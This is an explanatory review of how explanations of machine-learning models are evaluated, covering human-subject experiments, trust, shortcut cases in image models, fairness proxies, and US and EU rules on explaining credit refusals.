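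Some researchers ask clinicians whether the maps look sensible. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays at an average of 4.39 out of 5. The network had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so the review did not test whether the maps look suspicious when the network is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs them to.

### Predicting the model's output

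The natural test of whether an explanation is informative is whether it helps people predict the model's output, but this test is difficult to run. If participants see an explanation of the case they are predicting, it may reveal the answer. LIME, for example, displays an estimated probability. If the model is usually right, participants can also do well by ignoring the model and guessing the true label.

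Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid both problems. Thirty-two undergraduates, all with some training in computer science or statistics, predicted a neural network's outputs for film reviews or records of people's income. The network got half of the cases wrong. In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, they saw a case and the network's prediction for it, then predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and later with one.

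Without explanations, participants predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for income records. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1). A prototype method, which compares each case with typical examples, raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1), but it is itself a readable model, so its result isn't evidence about post-hoc explanation. The other improvements, including those from anchors and from a combination of four kinds of explanation, were not statistically significant.

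Even the result for LIME is fragile. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, enough to expect about one significant result by chance. The intervals are also wide, so some methods that appeared to fail could have helped by ten points. Participants always predicted without explanations first, so practice may account for part of any gain.

One example shows how a local explanation can fail to help a reader. The network rated a review positive but switched to negative when three words were replaced, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The anchor for the original review contained only the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each, compared with a starting value of 0.91, which suggested that changing them would not affect the prediction. Only 7 of the 13 answers given with explanations were correct, which is close to chance.

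Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed the reasons for a prediction. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, although they raised accuracy on income records by only 0.3 points. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Ratings and accuracy could still be weakly related, but a satisfaction survey would be a poor substitute for testing accuracy.

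Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people recruited online, about 720 of whom remained after screening. Each participant belonged to one group only, which removes the practice problem. They saw images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's output for new images without maps. Utility is the ratio of their accuracy to that of a group that had studied the same images without any maps:

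utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

Another group saw maps made without the model, which marked eye-catching parts of the image. This tests whether any picture beside the photograph would help by making people pay attention. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no map.

| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
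|---|---|---|---|
| Map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After the last round of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. This is good evidence that saliency maps can help people discover a shortcut they haven't been told about, at least when the shortcut covers a large area. But no method helped in the fox task, where people had to understand why an accurate network sometimes failed. With about 30 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone undetected.

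Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps fail on the fox task because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A map that highlights a fox's ear does not show whether the network responds to the ear's shape, colour or size. They also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This supports their hypothesis but does not establish it, because the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

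### Metric scores and benefit to people

The same experiment is one of the few to measure both an automatic score and the benefit to people. Colin and colleagues computed a deletion score for every method and compared it with utility. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. On the husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores.

They conclude that too much attention to faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful, which goes beyond the evidence. The two tasks on which maps helped provide only 12 pairs of scores, and a map can score well on a deletion test because the deletions produce strange images, not because the map describes the model. The result is evidence against using deletion tests in place of experiments with people, but it does not show whether a truly more faithful explanation would have helped people more.

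A measure of simplicity did somewhat better. The researchers measured it by the size of each map's JPEG file, since complicated pictures need larger files. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on the husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive. The researchers also cite earlier work in which agreement between maps and human annotations did not predict how well the maps helped people make decisions. So none of these scores has passed the check that Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for, in which a metric predicts how well people do at a particular task.

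*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) proposes replacing participants with AI models that can process text and images. The models take the same tests as people, and the paper compares whether their results rank the explanation methods in the same order as people's results do. In a test that involved classifying biographies, the models were already so accurate without advice that explanations had little room to improve their answers, so the paper moved this test to an appendix. The task has to be about as hard for the models as it is for people, which is difficult to arrange when the models keep improving.

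### Trust and warranted trust

An auditor benefits from being able to predict a model's outputs, but a loan officer has to decide when to follow them. In the ordinary sense, people trust a model if they rely on it. Their trust is warranted if they rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Researchers can easily measure how much people rely on a model and report the result as warranted trust.

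Suppose loan officers decide whether to grant loans, and follow a model's advice in 70% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Suppose also that showing them explanations raises both figures by 15 percentage points. The officers trust the model more but are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model is right in 80% of cases, their share of correct decisions still rises from 68% to 77%, because most of the extra advice they follow is good. If the model's accuracy falls to 40% in a recession, the same explanations lower the share of correct decisions from 64% to 61%.

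An improvement in average accuracy is not enough to show that participants' trust is warranted, so an experiment must also give them some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that made participants more likely to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy, even an explanation unrelated to the model. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

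In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people trust a model when that is warranted and distrust it when it isn't. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Depending on the group, the model used two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Every group received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

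In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to these four groups and a fifth that had no model. For each of 12 apartments, those with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then gave their own estimate of the price. Ten apartments were ordinary, while the other two had more bathrooms than bedrooms and were valued far too highly by the model. The researchers had registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

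People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow it significantly more closely on the ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

These were readable models rather than post-hoc explanations, which makes the result more worrying for post-hoc methods. A linear model's coefficients describe it exactly, so people can't have missed the mistakes because the explanation was unfaithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. When they added a note in a later experiment saying that such apartments were unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients nearly disappeared.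 People who saw the coefficients also corrected mistakes better when they had to estimate the price before seeing the model. A bank could use both ideas without choosing a new explanation method, by flagging unusual applications and asking officers to record their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction.

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that understanding a model's workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen says people instead need to run the model at will and see how it behaves, as heart patients learn to trust a pacemaker by checking their pulse. The apartment experiments support the claim that understanding is not sufficient. The claim that it is unnecessary is less convincing for the bank, because running a model reveals only the faults that someone thinks to test for, and the refused applicant cannot run it at all. Shen accepts that interpretability can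 reduce the testing needed and can help when people cannot specify exactly what they want from a model.

### What explanations add to the prediction

An explanation usually comes with a prediction, and the prediction alone may help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment that separated their effects. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively. The last increase, about seven of the 875 readings in each condition, was not statistically significant.

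If the researchers had compared only the first and last conditions, they could have reported that "explainable AI" raised accuracy by six points, although the prediction accounted for 5.2 of them. Because the order was fixed, the surgeons had the most practice by the time they saw the map, which may explain part of its small gain. They may also have been reluctant to change answers they had already given, which would have made the gain smaller.

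*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result, but its experiment lacked that middle condition. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. The explanation could have produced this improvement, but so could having already seen every image once, or the hint a heat map gives about what the network has found. With three readers, one person's habits could also affect the average considerably.

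The form of an explanation may matter more than the choice of saliency method. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Chen and colleagues gave non-experts either saliency explanations or similar past cases to help them classify income records and biographies. Only the similar cases improved performance over the control group, and on the income records, people given saliency explanations did worse than the control group. A past case includes its actual outcome, which is evidence about whether the prediction is right, while a feature score shows only what the model used, so the reader still has to judge whether the model should have used it.

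### Participants, tasks and interfaces

Most of the people in these experiments had little at stake. Online participants in the saliency experiment earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes, and those in the first apartment experiment earned $2.50. A loan officer sees thousands of applications and eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, so she may discover when an explanation is misleading. She may also stop reading explanations after the first week, which an eight-minute experiment could not detect. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

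Expertise does not guarantee careful reading either. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that even data scientists have misunderstood explanations they liked. Questionnaires can't detect such misunderstandings. The review of medical imaging rates one study as its most rigorous, an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactuals, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not clinicians, and higher trust is an advantage only if the trust is warranted. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

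Participants respond to the whole screen, which complicates any comparison. The note about unusual apartments changed how well people caught mistakes, though the model and its coefficients stayed the same. The bank's test with loan officers would therefore need another group that sees the score with an uninformative explanation in the same layout. If the real explanation helped no more than the uninformative one, the bank could attribute any improvement to the layout or to the extra attention it prompted.

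## Case reports from models in use: shortcuts, discrimination and credit refusals

In experiments with people, researchers choose the task and usually know the right answer. Case reports describe faults that nobody planted, in models trained on ordinary data, and the reasons lenders must give real applicants for refusing credit. They show what an explanation can add to an investigation, but rarely how often explanations help.

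### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The best-known cases concern transferability. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses well in a public collection of photographs. They drew saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, and for some photographs the maps highlighted a line of text in a corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a line, which named the photograph's source.

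The maps led the researchers to suspect that the classifier relied on the tag, and they tested this by editing photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it labelled a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. Ordinary accuracy figures could not have exposed the fault, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same tags. Testing on photographs from another source might have revealed a drop in accuracy, but would not have shown the reason for it.

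Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically, because thousands are too many to inspect one by one. An analyst then needs to look at only a few from each group, but still has to recognise when a group looks wrong.

In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated reports that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many of the researchers had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data and found that they did very well on held-out images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals.

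Testing showed that the networks' performance did not carry over to other hospitals. Saliency maps suggested why by highlighting features outside the lungs, such as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When the researchers altered suspect parts of the images, the networks' outputs changed.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that the explanations were still needed after the test at other hospitals, because a shortcut can also work at a second hospital. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that recognises the machine will pass the test at both. It may then fail at a third hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

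A more recent case involves models trained without labels. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look for defects in manufactured goods by comparing each item with normal ones. Their explanations indicated that one detector relied heavily on very fine detail in the images, much of it noise. When the researchers switched to a routine method of shrinking the photographs that smooths fine detail away, the detector missed many more defects, which showed that this reliance affected its performance.

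These were all research models, so the cases do not show that explanations prevented harm in a working hospital or factory.

### Why successes dominate the literature

Published case reports are not enough to estimate how often explanation maps reveal a model's shortcuts, because teams mostly publish their successes. A team might report that its horse classifier relies on photo credits, but a team that looks at a hundred maps and notices nothing odd usually has nothing to publish, even if its model relies on a shortcut that the maps failed to show. Few teams write up a suspicious map that turned out not to indicate a shortcut. Ten published discoveries could therefore come from ten models with shortcuts, a success rate of 100%, or from five hundred, a success rate of 2%.

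Shortcuts that are easy to see are also more likely to be published. Readers immediately understand why a classifier should not identify a horse by a text tag. Slightly too much reliance on the contrast of an X-ray is less striking in a picture, and the analyst may never notice it. Experiments with planted shortcuts avoid this problem because researchers know how many faults there are to find. In those experiments, people who did not know what to look for did much worse.

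The cases are still good evidence that explanations can suggest faults worth testing, even if the explanations are not faithful. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car would have shown that the horse classifier relied on the tag, even if the map had highlighted the tag by luck. The cases are much weaker evidence that a model is sound because its explanations look sensible. A bank should still test its model on later loans and in other regions, even if the explanations reveal nothing strange.

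### A zero score for the protected attribute

Fairness cases are harder to interpret because the feature that matters may not be in the model. Suppose a bank's model does not use applicants' ethnic group. It predicts a risk of 0.20 for every applicant and adds 0.10 for those living in a certain postcode. The bank refuses anyone above 0.25, so it refuses everyone in that postcode and nobody else. If 80% of ethnic group A and 20% of ethnic group B live there, those are also the groups' refusal rates.

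Shapley values with marginal averaging give ethnic group a contribution of zero for every applicant. This is correct, because changing ethnic group alone would not change any output. But it shows only that the model does not use ethnic group directly, and postcode acts as a proxy for it. Even if ethnic group were added as an input, its contribution might stay small, because the model could keep relying on postcode.

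Conditional averaging would give ethnic group a non-zero score, which an auditor could misread as evidence that the model uses it. She could find the gap in refusals between groups by counting them, then use feature scores to identify postcode as a possible cause. She would still need to test whether postcode predicts repayment within each group and whether a model without it would narrow the gap.

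In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 articles and identified seven typical claims about what explanations do for fairness. They found that the claims were often vague, simplistic, missing a stated ethical basis or inconsistent with what the methods could do. They asked anyone making such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the explanation would bring it about and who would benefit.

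Their survey covers arguments rather than measured outcomes, so it does not show that explanations fail to make models fairer. But it does show why the claim "explanations improve fairness" is too vague to test. A testable claim in the postcode example would be that auditors who see feature scores find the cause of the gap sooner than auditors who see only refusal rates.

### Explanations from an interested party

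A bank that explains a credit refusal may prefer that nobody finds a fault in its model, whereas the researchers in the shortcut cases were looking for one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such a situation adversarial in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, because the giver and receiver of the explanation have opposing interests.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for meeting the aims of transparency laws. They argue that post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous for this purpose, because the provider can choose among several defensible explanations and the recipient cannot show that the choice was wrong. Providers can also make the explanations of a discriminatory model look harmless.

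This argument, like the theorems on uninformative explanations, is weaker when an examiner can run the model. But she could do most of her work without the bank's explanations, which supports the suggestion that lawmakers consider other ways to reach the same goals.

### The American duty to give reasons

Credit refusals are a useful test of the argument because American lenders have had to explain them for decades. Shanklin and colleagues trace the duty to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Legislators expected that lenders who had to state their reasons would be less likely to discriminate. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and be able to correct errors.

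Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal reasons" for a refusal, or a notice that the applicant may ask for them. The reasons must be specific. As the CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation. Its official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several rules for lenders:

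- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The example is the age of a car.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

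Shanklin and colleagues read the accuracy rule as a legal requirement of faithfulness. The car example supports this reading, since the lender must give the true reason even when the applicant may find it implausible. But an applicant whose faithful notice lists only "length of residence" can only check that the bank has the right address history. She does not learn how much longer she would have needed to stay at her address.

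An explanation of the model may also cover only part of the decision. If a loan officer reviews and refuses an application that scored in a borderline range, the CFPB requires reasons from both the scoring system and the review.

The rules on discrimination have recently changed more than the rules on notices. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB applied the notice duty to complex models. In the second, it told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were not the accurate and specific ones. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the agency withdrew both circulars in 2025, but the statute, the notice requirements and the official interpretation still apply.

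On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act because of its unequal effects on different groups, known as disparate impact. The rule states that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. It keeps the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and that the rule would take effect on 21 July.

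The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs challenged the rule in court on 27 May. They argue that the change contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts (NFHA, 2026). The amended provisions are in effect, and the blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the parties will not finish filing their arguments until 12 January 2027.

After the change, the invented bank would not violate the Act, as the CFPB reads it, just by refusing 80% of one group and 20% of another. It would still have to name postcode in its notices if postcode was a principal reason for refusal. Even if every notice were accurate, an applicant could not infer the difference in refusal rates from her own notice.

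### How a bank might select the reasons

A simple scorecard gives each factor its own points, so the lender can see where an applicant lost the most points. Under the official interpretation, the lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants. The lender may also use any other method with "substantially similar" results.

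These comparisons are harder to apply when factors interact, because no factor then has points of its own. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a solution, for which the bank later filed a patent application. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure with these main steps:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
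2. Convert the applicant's and the reference's default probabilities *p* to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and take the difference.
3. Put closely related features, such as several measures of late payment, into one group.
4. Divide the difference among the groups by Shapley values, measured against that one reference.
5. Report the groups with the largest Shapley values as the reasons.

For an additive model, each Shapley value is the factor's term for the applicant minus its term for the reference. If the references are applicants who barely passed, averaging the values over them gives the same ranking as the first method in the official interpretation. That method and the Shapley procedure can therefore differ only if they use different references or the model has interactions.

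Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers. In their neural network, more late payments or credit inquiries could not lower the predicted risk. They set the refusal threshold at a default probability of 25% and compared applicants with a favourable reference profile, which had a probability of 1.6%. The table shows how two refused applicants' differences from that profile divide among the groups.

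| Group of features | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Late payments | 0% | 75.7% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |

Grouping features affects the reasons the riskier applicant would be given. When the researchers scored every feature separately, the four largest contributions came from accounts 30 days late, the amount past due, length of credit history and accounts 60 days late, so a notice with four reasons would have listed much the same problem, late payment, three times.

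Groups can also be too broad. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, put credit limit, balance and utilization (the share of available credit in use) into one group because the third follows from the other two. They point out that a large Shapley contribution from the group does not show which of the three the notice should name. The lender still has to turn "revolving credit" into a specific reason.

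### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Shanklin and colleagues ask which of the procedure's choices the law supports, and they examine two closely. One is the reference profile, which they argue should lie near the standard for approval because the notice explains why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her. A profile near that standard fits the official example that uses applicants who barely passed, and it shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

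Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but do not use one in their demonstration. For the applicant with a 29.4% risk, the log odds are −0.88, the threshold is −1.10 and the reference is −4.12, so the procedure explains a difference of 3.24. Only 0.22 of that, about 7%, is the gap between her and approval. The rest is the gap between someone who barely qualifies and someone with an excellent record.

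The law permits a reference near the passing score but does not require one, because the official interpretation also accepts a comparison with all applicants, whose average may be far from that score. A lender that used the favourable profile would have to show that its reasons were substantially similar to those from one of these two methods.

Even if a rule required reference applicants to be near the approval threshold, the main reason given for a refusal could still depend on which ones were chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had barely passed. One refused applicant had a serious recent delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had barely passed, delinquency contributed most to her refusal. They then compared her with barely passing applicants whose delinquency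 histories were more like hers. This group used 27% of their available credit on average, and revolving credit became the leading reason.

Neither her record nor the model had changed. The broad sample seems closer to the official example, which does not mention choosing people who resemble the applicant. But the similar group may be more useful to her, since it shows how people with comparable payment problems obtained credit. A notice with several reasons could include both, so the choice of group matters most when the list is short or there are many factors to choose from.

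Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish the reasons for a refusal from the evidence that a feature provides about default. Suppose 10% of applicants who match this one on every other feature default, and the figure is 20% among those who also match on use of credit. Use of credit is then evidence of higher risk, but it may not be a principal reason for the score. That depends on how the model used the feature and on the baseline used for comparison. Since the notice must describe the factors the model scored, evidence about default cannot replace an explanation of the model.

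### Two factors that matter together

The other choice that Shanklin and colleagues examine is how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally:

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor improves |
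|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice named. If the credit bureau had recorded utilization wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

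Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. It gives no credit to two warning signs when either has the same effect as both together, even if they caused the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not determine how to rank factors that interact. Dividing the joint effect between the factors avoids counting it twice, but helping applicants find errors is a reason to rank first the factors whose correction would change the result most.

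Part of the conflict comes from the two-reason limit, since a notice with four reasons would name every factor in this example. But real models often have more than four factors that count against an applicant, so the lender has to leave some out. A bank can follow the Shapley procedure exactly and still be unable to cite a rule that makes its ranking the right one. This ambiguity worries Bordt and colleagues, and here it arises without any intention to mislead.

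### European rights to an explanation

In Europe, people subject to certain automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a customer's right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because of the assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step would be sufficient.

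The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation and can tell an applicant more than the words "length of residence". But the ruling does not prescribe an algorithm, so it leaves open which changes to report and how many.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a further right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists most assessments of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The right applies only where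 other EU law does not already provide it, so whether it applies to lenders may depend on the ruling in C-203/22.

Article 86 concerns both the main elements of a decision and the system's role in it. A feature attribution does not describe that role. For example, it would not show whether a loan officer could overrule the score or ever did. The bank would have to supply those facts from its own procedures.

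The 2025 ruling also requires companies that refuse to explain a score because the details are trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. An authority that obtains enough information to test the model does not have to rely on the company's choice of explanation, but a customer who does not bring a complaint still does.
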